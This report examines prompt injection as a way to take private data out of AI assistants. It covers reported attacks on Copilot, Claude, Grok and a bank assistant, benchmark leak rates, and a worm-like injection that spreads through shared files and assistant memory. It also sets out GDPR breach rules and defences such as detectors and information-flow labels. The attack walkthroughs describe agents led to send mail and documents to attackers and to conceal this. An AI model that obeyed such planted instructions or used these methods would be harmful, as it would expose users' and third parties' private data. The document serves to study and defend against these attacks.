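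A list of approved destinations has a related weakness, because an attacker may also be able to use an approved address. EchoLeak used a Microsoft service as a relay. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* describes an attack by the security firm Oasis on Anthropic's Claude, whose code environment could connect to Anthropic's own interface but not to other companies' servers. Instructions hidden in a link that opened a new chat could make Claude search the victim's past conversations and upload what it found to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic had fixed one of the three flaws involved and was working on the others when the article appeared.

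### Has anyone used this against real people?

Attackers are probably using injected instructions to steal private data, but public accounts don't show how many people, if any, have lost data. In late April 2026, researchers at Google and the security firm Forcepoint reported that attackers were using hidden instructions against AI systems in ordinary use, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026). Freestone lists stolen data and login details among the results.

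None of the product cases above has a known victim, but these attacks can go unnoticed. The attacker in EchoLeak could instruct Copilot not to mention the mail, and a proposal to meet on 7 May looks the same whether or not it reveals a private figure. Microsoft was better placed than most companies to check for theft, because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. A company whose assistant leaks data through domain lookups would have to know which odd-looking domain names to search for.

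Flaws also stay open for some time after researchers report them. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* reported that a researcher at the security firm Adversa could make Grok send a user's chats and personal information to an attacker. The hidden instructions were encrypted, so filters that scan for suspicious wording didn't recognise them, but the assistant could decrypt them. The researcher had told Grok's developer in June, and the attack still worked. Earlier the same week, another attack had made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password, more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

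### Which data leaks most easily

An open channel matters only if the model follows the instructions. Banks are an obvious concern because anyone can send a customer money with a short message attached. In April 2026, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) described a test on Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme sent a transfer of €0.02 with instructions in its description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the bank's assistant read the description and delivered a convincing phishing message. The test aimed to trick the customer rather than to take data directly from the assistant. Their firm, Blue41, sells protection against such attacks.

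Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, measured direct leaks from a fictitious banking agent. They used the 16 banking tasks, such as paying a bill, from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing attacks on agents. While the agent worked, it read a planted message that posed as an urgent request from the customer and asked for personal details by email. In earlier AgentDojo attacks, the attacker sought only data within their reach, such as a security code in an email, but here the attacker wanted anything the agent had seen during the task.

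The attack had four versions, which asked for the account balance and address, the balance and password, all three, or the password alone. An attempt succeeded if the agent disclosed any of the requested personal data. Across the four versions, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time against most of the six models and 40% of the time against Llama 4.

Those averages hide large differences between kinds of data. When the attacker asked only for the balance and address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet disclosed them in 93% of attempts and Llama 4 in 55%. When the attacker asked only for the password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time. When asked for both the balance and the password, some models disclosed the balance but not the password. An attacker can choose the wording that works best, so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the 93% rate is a better measure of the risk than the average.

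Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training. That seems likely, since models learn from many examples not to repeat passwords, while people often email their addresses for good reasons. A model can recognize a password as sensitive from the word "password" alone, but whether sharing an address is harmful depends on who receives it.

The models also sometimes leaked passwords. When the attacker asked for the balance and password together, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 3 of 16 tasks and Llama 4 in 2 of 16. When the attacker asked for all three items, most of the models disclosed the password at least once. Asking for the password alongside ordinary details seems to have made it easier to extract.

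The researchers then wrote 32 more tasks, for a total of 48, with over 30 types of personal data, and tested GPT-4o on them. About 15% of attacks succeeded. Attacks worked most often on tasks that involved looking up account information or checking someone's identity, and less often on tasks that moved money. This is probably because an injected request to find and report personal data resembles the lookups the agent is already doing.

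Knowing the names of the model and the user helped attackers modestly. GPT-4o followed the instructions in 12.7% of the messages that addressed "the model" on behalf of "the user", and in 16.8% of those that used the correct names of both.

Newer models have replaced all six, so the rates don't describe the assistants people use now. The attacks were also simple, and the conversations were synthetic. The finding that a model's caution depends on the type of data is probably more durable. Balances, addresses and other everyday details were less protected.

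### Instructions that travel in shared files

An attack may reach people who never received anything from the attacker. Greshake and colleagues predicted that hidden instructions could spread like a computer worm, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) tests whether this can happen between assistants with no direct connection. Each user has a separate assistant with a private memory, so the assistants can affect each other only through the files their users exchange.

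Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise a report in which an attacker has planted instructions.

1. The assistant saves the attacker's goal in its memory, along with an instruction to pass every new document through a certain web service. The goal could be anything from recommending a brand to running the attacker's software.
2. A week later, Alice asks for a handover note for Bob. The assistant writes it and sends it to the service, which belongs to the attacker.
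3. The service inserts a fresh copy of the instructions and returns the note. Alice gives it to Bob.
4. Bob's assistant reads the note and saves the instructions. Its next document goes to the attacker too.

The attacker therefore receives both Alice's and Bob's documents without having targeted Bob. Separate memory stores prevent the mix-ups of pooled memory, but they don't stop this attack, because each assistant saves the instructions in its own user's store. Bob also has no reason to distrust a note from Alice. A file from a trusted colleague meets the condition about text that an attacker can influence if the colleague's assistant helped write it.

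The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people in settings such as customer support, healthcare and home life. They ran each group twice with each of four models, and each run started with one planted file. They had tuned the instructions for each model on other groups. The last three columns show how often the instructions passed along a chain of at least one, two or four assistants.

| Model | Assistants that saved the goal | Chain of one | Chain of two | Chain of four |
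|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. To correct for this, the researchers estimated the probability *p* that a chain continues at each hand-over, so that the chance of its reaching length *h* is

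*S*(*h*) = *S*(1) × *p*^(*h* − 1)

For GPT-5.6 Luna, *p* was 0.71, which gives 0.80 × 0.71³, or about 29%, for a chain of four. The simulations showed 24%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, *p* was 0.98, which gives 94%, but the simulations showed 76%. Short simulations therefore missed much more of the spread for that model.

In three larger groups of 30 people, each with three planted files, the instructions reached 60–80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A few popular files caused most of the infections. One document led to 22 of the 30 infections in its group and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Clearing an assistant's memory therefore isn't enough, because the assistant can pick up the instructions again from the next infected file it reads.

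Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants also sent documents to the attacker's service. The rate is high partly by design, because the instructions spread through that service. Even so, the attacker gets a copy of each document whether or not anyone else picks up the instructions from it. In a version without the service, the assistants had to reproduce the instructions from memory, and the wording got worse each time they passed it on.

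The attack might be harder outside the simulation. Every assistant in a group used the same model, so instructions tuned for that model worked on all of them. They all ran in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. By default, OpenClaw doesn't screen what it saves and can contact any public website. The simulation didn't include commercial assistants such as Muse, which may have safeguards that OpenClaw lacks.

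Finding instructions that worked on the stronger models also took far more effort. GPT-5.6 Luna required 4,002 test jobs. The researchers stopped working on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. About a fifth of runs were reaching a second assistant by then, and Luna's results had looked similarly poor at the same stage. The researchers expect better models to make the attack more expensive but not impossible.

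Parts of such attacks have already appeared outside these simulations. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites Riegler and Gautam, who counted 506 posts with injected instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It also cites an OpenAI report that instructions able to copy themselves into mail, files and Slack messages emerged while the company was training its models to resist attacks. OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulated tools.

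## Is a prompt injection that takes data out a privacy breach?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a prompt injection that takes data out is usually a privacy breach if it gives personal data about real people to someone with no right to it. If researchers only demonstrate the flaw on their own test accounts, there is no breach, although the company may still have protected its users badly. The GDPR applies to AI agents as it does to any other software that handles personal data.

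### What the GDPR requires

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, that data. Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person. Because the definition includes accidents, a breach doesn't require an attacker.

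The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) classify an unauthorised disclosure as a confidentiality breach. Under the guidelines, personal data breaches are only one kind of security incident.

Other GDPR duties apply even if no data leaks. Article 5(1)(f) requires organisations to protect personal data against unauthorised processing, and Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. Article 25 requires them to build data protection into a system's design and, by default, to use only the data needed for each purpose. A company can therefore violate Article 32 without a breach, for instance by leaving open a dangerous flaw that nobody exploits.

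A company can also suffer a breach without violating Article 32. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a theft of data from Bulgaria's tax agency (case C-340/21). The court held that a successful attack doesn't in itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency has to show its security was adequate.

Most duties after a breach fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Under Article 33, it must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people concerned if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It must keep a record of every breach, even those it needn't report. Failing to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

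These notification rules may soon become looser. A controller must now notify the regulator unless a risk is unlikely. Under changes the European Commission proposed in November 2025, it would have to do so only if a *high* risk is likely, and it would have 96 hours (LexBlog, 2025). *Digital Rulebook* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, supported both changes on 21 October 2026. They are not yet law. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), published on 24 November, negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position.

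### Four cases

*What is a personal data breach?*, from Poland's regulator UODO, lists three conditions that an incident must meet to count as a breach. The incident must concern personal data that the organisation handles, it must result in an outcome listed in Article 4(12), such as unauthorised disclosure, and a violation of security rules must have caused it. The table applies these conditions to four kinds of case, with two versions of the last.

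| Case | Other people's personal data? | Unauthorised disclosure? | Failure of security? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers use a flaw to take data from their own test accounts | No | No | Yes | Not a personal data breach, but possibly a violation of Article 32 |
| An attacker uses the same flaw on a real mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Personal data breach |
| Pooled memory shows Alice Bob's hospital appointment, with no attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Personal data breach |
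| An agent announces Bob's clinic visit to colleagues who may read his calendar | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Probably a different violation |
| An agent answers Alice in a shared channel and shows Carol another designer's pay | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed, but probably a breach |

Check Point's demonstration with a fake doctor belongs in the first row, because the patient was a test user. The company still has to fix the flaw and find out whether anyone else has used it. The EDPB allows a short investigation before the 72 hours start, because a controller counts as aware only once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data.

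Claroc's researchers, by contrast, opened strangers' pages when they studied Muse's shared links, though they meant no harm. The EDPB gives the example of someone who tells a company that they have accidentally received a customer's data and provides proof, which leaves no doubt that the company is aware of a breach. If the GDPR covered the shared pages, Claroc's report on 8 October would probably have started Meta's deadline for notifying the regulator. Meta could reply that the users chose to share the pages, though they presumably meant to share them only with the people who got the link.

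An attacker who uses such a flaw to take messages from a real mailbox may cause a breach even if the assistant had valid permission to read them. The definition covers disclosure as well as access, and the attacker had no permission to receive the messages. *AI in Business Operations*, a law firm's article on eh.at, concludes that a jailbreak or injection may be a personal data breach if it exposes personal data without authorisation, but that a harmless one involving no personal data is not.

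By that test, the leak in Bhatt and colleagues' example is not a personal data breach, because what Bob learned from the 7 May meeting date was a project's revenue, which is not information about a person. Other laws protect business secrets like this one. The answer would change if Bob had used the same trick to learn a colleague's salary. The reply would still contain only a date, but the Court of Justice recently accepted that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether they can identify the person. Bob can read the code he designed, so for him the date is information about a colleague. The ruling concerned data with the names replaced by codes, not hidden messages, and a court might see the matter differently.

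Proving that an injection took data can be harder than classifying the theft as a breach. The EDPB says that a company that loses a USB stick of unencrypted data has to notify even if it can't tell whether anyone has read the stick, because the data is missing. An injection leaves the original emails in the mailbox, so a firm that keeps no record of what its agent fetched and sent may not find anything to report. Poor records don't excuse the firm, however, because under the GDPR organisations are also expected to have measures that establish immediately whether a breach has taken place.

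Leaks with no attacker are the easiest to classify of the cases that seem open to dispute. The EDPB states that security incidents include those arising from an organisation's internal processing, so a faulty cache or a memory store that doesn't record whose data it holds can cause a breach. The ChatGPT leak of March 2023, in which a software fault gave users one another's records, fits the definition for the same reason. But if the two bank balances that a Muse user received were invented, nobody's data leaked and there was no breach. A company therefore has to find out whether its model invented the data before it can decide whether to notify.

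Oversharing is the hardest case to classify. An agent that announces Bob's clinic appointment to his team violates contextual integrity, but everyone it tells already had access to his calendar. In law, the agent more likely violates Article 25 of the GDPR and the duty of data minimisation in Article 5(1)(c), which is to use no more data than a purpose needs.

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) illustrates minimisation in its 2026 guidance on agents, *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos*. In its example, an agent needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the list and process everyone's details, or it could ask the organiser about that one employee. The AEPD adds that a human doing the job would face the same choice.

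Carol's case is different because she had no right to see the other designer's pay. Lawyers could still disagree on whether this was a breach of *security*, because every permission check worked as designed. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)* explains that processing data without a legal basis violates the GDPR but isn't necessarily a personal data breach if no security incident occurs. The law firm Freshfields found official guidelines of little help in deciding where a breach of security begins, and notes that the company has to prove that an incident falls outside the definition.

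Carol's case is probably a breach. Regulators have long treated an email sent to the wrong people as a breach, even though the mail system worked correctly. An agent that posts a salary to the wrong audience makes the same mistake. If permission checks were enough to avoid a finding of breach, companies would have less reason to check who reads the agent's answer.

### The people in the mailbox

A security team usually describes an attack by the product involved, the route the data took and the number of customers affected. Microsoft, for example, said that EchoLeak affected no customers. But the GDPR protects everyone the data is about, including people who have never used the product.

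Suppose an attacker takes 50 emails from Alice's work mailbox. The emails include a colleague's sick note, a job applicant's CV, a supplier's bank details and a friend's account of a divorce. The vendor might count one affected customer, Alice's firm, and the firm might count one compromised user. But the colleague, applicant, supplier and friend have all lost control of private information, and perhaps so have the friend's husband and children. None of them chose the assistant or could have changed its settings. The AEPD includes effects on such people among those that agents can have, because an agent may process data about people outside the intended group when it finds that data in its surroundings or memory.

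Fixing the flaw stops further thefts but does not retrieve the 50 emails. The consequences the EDPB lists, such as identity theft, fraud, discrimination and damage to reputation, can come long after the fix. The supplier can warn its bank and the applicant can watch for fraudulent loans, but only if somebody tells them. This is the practical reason for Article 34, and why a vendor's announcement of a patch is not enough.

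Notifying the people mentioned in the stolen emails is harder than notifying customers. The firm would have to read the emails to identify them, and it may have only a first name for some. When contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, Article 34 of the GDPR allows a public announcement instead. A notice can also cause harm. If Alice had written to HR about Bob's drinking, a letter telling Bob that an attacker had obtained an email about him would reveal that someone had complained. The firm could reduce that risk by describing the stolen material in general terms.

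### Would this flood the regulators?

Some people object that treating every injection flaw as a breach would overwhelm regulators with reports. This is plausible. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, received more than 2,700 breach notifications in 2025. If 3,000 Spanish firms used the same assistant and each reported the same flaw, the AEPD would receive more than a year's worth of notifications in three days.

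Too many notices would also harm the people who receive them. The AEPD calculates that breach notices in 2025 averaged four per Spanish citizen, and someone who gets many notices about theoretical risks may ignore the one about a stolen bank account. Another objection is that the attacker committed the wrong, yet a company that took every reasonable precaution would have a breach on its record alongside companies that took none.

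Applying the definition properly answers most of the first objection. Neither the Slack AI attack nor EchoLeak has a known victim, so the demonstrations alone would have required no notification. A flaw that attackers have used would produce many reports, because the vendor has to inform every customer whose data was affected. But the EDPB says a vendor may notify regulators on its customers' behalf if their contracts authorise it. The regulator could then deal mainly with one company that knows the facts, although each customer would remain legally responsible for notifying.

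Reporting a breach also does not amount to admitting poor security. The EDPB accepts in a short summary of its guidelines that breaches can occur despite appropriate security, and the Court of Justice's ruling on Bulgaria's tax agency supports this. A report can still lead to an investigation that finds poor security, but staying silent is riskier because regulators can punish the failure to notify and the poor security as separate violations.

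The EU's proposed changes would address the objection by raising the threshold for notifying the regulator. If Bob receives a cached summary of Alice's invoice and learns that she is paying employment lawyers, her employer might have to notify the regulator under the present rule but probably wouldn't under the proposal. Small accidents of this kind may be the most common form of cross-user leakage, and the proposal would reduce official reports, which are one of the few ways to learn how often they happen.

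The change would also remove a useful step. At present, a controller can report a moderate risk to the regulator, which can advise it on whether to tell the people affected and can order it to do so. Under the proposal, the controller would have to tell the regulator and the people affected only if the risk was high. A controller that wrongly judged the risk to be moderate would tell nobody, so the regulator could not correct the mistake.

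### Who has to answer for the leak

The firm that deploys an assistant at work is normally the controller. The AEPD considers a company that provides the agent as a service to be a processor, meaning an organisation that handles personal data on the controller's behalf. Both have security duties under Article 32. If the provider also uses the data for its own purposes, such as training its models, it will generally be a controller for that use.

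Suppose that a vendor discovers that an attacker has used hidden instructions to take mail from Alice's firm and from many others.

1. The vendor must tell each of those firms "without undue delay". It doesn't assess the risk first, because that is the controller's job.
2. Alice's firm counts as aware when the vendor's message arrives, say at 4 p.m. on Monday. It has until 4 p.m. on Thursday to notify its regulator.
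3. During that time the firm works out whose data the attacker took and how serious the risk is. It can report what it knows and send the rest later.
4. If the risk is likely to be high, the firm tells the people concerned as soon as it reasonably can.

The firm has the main legal duties, but the vendor usually has the logs and is the only one that can fix the flaw. This can leave firms unaware of a danger for months, as happened with EchoLeak. Articles 33 and 34 apply to breaches, so they didn't require Microsoft to warn its customers about a flaw that it believed nobody had used. A contract can require such a warning. Lewis Silkin (2026) recommends that contracts at every layer of an agent's supply chain settle who is responsible for security and for managing breaches.

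*AI Data Breach Risks, Cases, and Prevention* (2026), by the compliance company GDPRLocal, explains that Article 82 of the GDPR lets people who suffer harm claim compensation from whichever responsible party is best able to pay. A processor is liable only if it neglected its own duties or ignored the controller's instructions. Whoever pays can recover a share from the other responsible parties.

The AEPD does not accept, as a general answer, that the employee who approved the message is to blame. Users and supervisors can have clearly assigned responsibilities, within limits, but these don't replace the controller's duty to choose and design the system carefully. Alice could not have seen that a proposal to meet on 7 May contained a revenue figure, so it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible.

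The answer is less clear when Alice uses a personal agent on her own mailbox. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so she would not have to notify anyone if an attacker took her friends' messages. The AEPD leaves household use out of its guidance but notes that legal duties may still arise. The company that provides the agent isn't exempt, but it may have no relationship with Alice's friends and no way to contact them. Her friends, who had little say in the matter, may therefore never learn that their messages were taken. If Alice connects the same agent to her work mail, the exemption doesn't cover that use, and her employer may be responsible for a tool it never approved.

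### What regulators expect of agents

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its early views on agents in January 2026. It holds that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It also identifies the division between controllers and processors along the supply chain as a new difficulty. Inside Privacy points out that the ICO expressly didn't intend the report as guidance, so a firm can use it to anticipate the regulator's concerns but not to prove compliance.

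The AEPD went into more detail the following month, listing indirect prompt injection under threats from unauthorised processing. Its examples include EchoLeak's method of hiding private data in an image's address. This supports treating such a theft as a breach even though the assistant used valid permissions. The AEPD classes a slower leak, in which someone pieces together a secret from many harmless-looking answers, as a threat from *authorised* processing.

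The AEPD also recommends a "Rule of 2" as a minimum. An agent may do any two of the following, but not all three without further safeguards: process uncontrolled information, access sensitive data, and act automatically. For example, the AEPD says a firm should not allow an agent to read unscreened mail, have unrestricted access to sensitive information and send replies by itself.

The rule is not law, but a firm that ignored it would find it harder to show that its security was appropriate. Following the rule does not guarantee that security is appropriate. The assistant that proposed 7 May followed it, because Alice approved the reply before it went out.

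### The ChatGPT leak in Rome and Seoul

Regulators in at least two countries acted over the March 2023 leak, starting with Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante. On 30 March it barred OpenAI from handling data about people in Italy, and according to GDPRLocal, ChatGPT returned there about a month later. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026) lists the four alleged violations: failing to notify the Garante of the breach within 72 hours, training ChatGPT on personal data without a valid legal basis, not being open enough about this, and having no system for checking users' ages. The Garante attributed only about €320,000 of the fine to the failure to notify.

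A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* explains that the court ruled only on which regulator had authority, not on whether OpenAI had broken the rules. Under the GDPR, a company whose processing crosses borders deals mainly with the regulator of the EU country where it is established. The Garante opened its case in January 2024, and Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment on 15 February. The court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland, because it had not yet reached a final decision. The Garante had argued that it could keep a case about violations that were already complete, but the court found no legal basis for that distinction.

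The ruling therefore neither clears OpenAI of failing to notify nor confirms the charge. The decision that imposed the €15 million fine no longer stands, so it is a poor precedent for AI leaks.

In July 2023, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined OpenAI a much smaller amount, 3.6 million won (roughly $3,000), for failing to report the leak within the 24 hours that Korean law then allowed. The leak had exposed the data of 687 people in South Korea. The commission did not penalise the security failure itself, because it was hard to conclude that OpenAI had neglected the precautions people would normally expect. OpenAI therefore had to report a leak for which it was not found at fault.

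### How American law differs

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, health insurers and the companies that handle records for them. Under HIPAA's notification rule, a breach is a use or disclosure of health records that the privacy rules don't permit and that compromises the information. The rule presumes a compromise unless the organisation can show a low probability of one, based on factors such as who received the data and whether they actually viewed it.

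HIPAA's test doesn't depend on a breach of security in the GDPR's sense. If a hospital agent sent a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person, the disclosure would be presumed a breach even if all the agent's permission checks had worked, so a case like Carol's would be less open to dispute. But HIPAA generally doesn't apply to an ordinary employer's calendar, so it wouldn't protect Bob's clinic appointment.

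Every state also has its own breach notification law. Most protect only listed kinds of information, typically a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driving licence number or the details needed to use a bank account. Many also cover medical information or passwords. If an attacker took Alice's 50 emails, the firm might have to notify the supplier whose bank details were among them, but under most state laws it would not have to notify the friend who had written about a divorce.

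## Which defences stop injected instructions from taking data out?

The most dependable defence is ordinary code that checks who will receive the data, because its decision doesn't depend on whether an attacker has fooled the model. But it covers only the transfers that pass through it, and it blocks some legitimate work. Developers also try to make models less likely to follow planted instructions. This worked every time in some recent tests, but a model that passes those tests may still follow a planted instruction later.

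### Making the model harder to fool

Developers train models on practice tasks that contain planted instructions, and reward them for carrying on with what the user asked. Software can also mark untrusted text. For example, it might insert a random character between the words of Bob's email and tell the model never to follow instructions in text that contains the character. Bob can't predict the character, so he can't fake the end of the marked passage. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that the company combines it with a detector called Prompt Shields. A detector is a separate program, often a smaller model, that looks for planted instructions before the agent acts on them. An output filter searches the agent's finished message for private data.

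All of these methods judge text by its content, so an attacker can look for wording that gets past them. The model still reads a marked email and may obey the instructions in it. An output filter would miss the reply about 7 May. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) describes leaks in which the message contains no private fact, but the recipient can infer one from the context. If an assistant invites Bob to a meeting with HR and asks him to bring his laptop and door pass, he can guess that he is about to lose his job.

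Many published filters have failed in tests where attacks were adapted to them, so a good result against a fixed list of known attacks may be weak evidence that a filter works.

### Success rates in 2026

VentureBeat reports that Anthropic publishes more detail about these attacks than OpenAI or Google. The fullest figures are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), which describes the tests on that model.

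Some of the tests use attacks from public competitions in which the security firm Gray Swan invites people to trick AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from the entries, covering 37 scenarios, that tended to work on several models. The results combine attacks meant to make the agent send out private data, destroy data, make payments or compromise a system. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the stated number of attempts.

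| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often when it operated a computer through the screen (4.1% within 15 attempts). When it called tools, as Alice's mail assistant does, the rate was 0.0%.

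Attack success rates depend on the attacks as much as on the model. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, probably because Anthropic's results included 670 more attacks.

Cheaper models can be less resistant to injected instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted the Gray Swan attacks less well than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. A firm that uses a small model to sort its mail should therefore not rely on the figures for a larger one. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported.

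Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against attacks refined through earlier attempts. For the coding and desktop tests, it used Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks by trial and error on the same scenarios as the test. The browser test used attacks that people had developed against an older model.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success rate, model alone | Success rate with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
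|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Desktop | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The safeguard was a detector, and in the browser test Anthropic added a second program that blocks dangerous tool calls. None of the 1,100 browser attempts succeeded, which rules out a success rate above about 0.3% for attacks of that kind. The result is weaker evidence about attacks tailored to the safeguards.

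The desktop result is a large improvement on the February figures for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on that model, working as a desktop agent, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that attackers broke 78.6% of cases within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards.

The stronger coding attacks succeeded more than half the time against the system as a whole, but every success was against an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a classifier that sends requests that seem to involve hacking to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.1, and it sent about 64% of the requests there. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. This probably overstates Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most dangerous. But customers use the whole system, and the safeguard against hacking made that system more vulnerable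 to injected instructions.

The conditions favoured the attacker, who had practised on the exact scenarios. A real attacker rarely knows how a firm has set up its assistant, and 200 attempts might attract attention.

### Why 1% per attempt becomes 63%

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it has a 99% chance of failure. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

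1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63.4%

The attacker succeeds once per 100 attempts on average, but the number varies by chance. In any 100 attempts, the attacker has about a 37% chance of no successes, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more.

An attacker can also target people other than Alice. Anthropic points out that the same email can be sent to a thousand mailboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. Even if each attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, roughly Fable 5.1's rate on the Gray Swan attacks, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one victim.

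Repeated attempts at an attack are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, independent attempts would succeed at least once in 38% of cases after ten tries and 99% after a hundred, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. One reason is that some scenarios are harder to break than others. In Fable 5.1's first coding test, nine of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts on each. If every attempt had had the same 9.26% chance of success, all 40 would almost certainly have been broken.

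Some situations are much safer than the published average, and others are much less safe. An attacker gains more from finding a weaker target than from repeating an attack that has failed many times, and a firm can't tell from the average whether it is one of the weaker targets. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

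### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control accepts that an attacker may fool the model and checks where the data goes. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976. Applied to an agent, it has three steps:

1. When an item enters the system, ordinary code labels it with its source and its permitted readers. For an email, the code can take both from the addresses, and for a file it can use the ACL.
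2. When the software or the model makes something new out of several items, the code combines their labels. The result keeps every source, but only the readers that all the items have in common.
3. Before anything leaves, the code compares the recipients with the permitted readers and refuses the send if any recipient is missing from the list.

If *z* is made from *x* and *y*, and *R* is the set of recipients, the rules are

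sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

send *z* to *R* only if *R* ⊆ readers(*z*)

The sign ∪ means everyone on either list, ∩ means only those on both, and ⊆ means that every recipient is on the list of readers.

In the example where Bob's mail hides a request to propose Project X's revenue as a date, the revenue figure could be in a message from the finance director to Alice.

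| Step | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's mail arrives | Bob | Alice, Bob |
| The search fetches the message about revenue | Finance director | Alice, finance director |
| The model drafts a reply from both | Bob, finance director | Alice |
| The assistant tries to send the draft to Bob | Bob, finance director | Alice, so the software refuses |

The software refuses because the draft depends on a message that Bob may not read, so it doesn't have to recognise "7 May" as a revenue figure. Participant-aware access control would have kept that message out of the context, whereas labels allow the assistant to use it in an answer for Alice alone.

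Data is difficult to track through the model because nobody can tell which parts of the context influenced a sentence, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a design in which a running label sums up everything the program has read so far. If Alice's assistant reads the finance director's message, it can't write to Bob later in the same session, even to arrange lunch. The software can avoid some of these restrictions by starting each task with an empty context.

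Labels can also block a legitimate reply. Suppose Bob's email contains no injected instructions, and the assistant checks Alice's calendar, which only she may read. The reply "Thursday is difficult" draws on the calendar, so the software refuses to send it to Bob. The firm needs an exception, such as labelling the output of a busy-times calendar tool as readable by anyone Alice writes to. Someone has to write each exception, and each one may let data out.

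Bhattarai and Vu combine labels with a fixed list of actions. The model proposes an action from the list, ordinary code decides whether to allow it, and a trusted program carries it out. They say this doesn't prevent harm through actions the user is allowed to take, so a user with permission to send email can still send something damaging.

### CaMeL and FIDES

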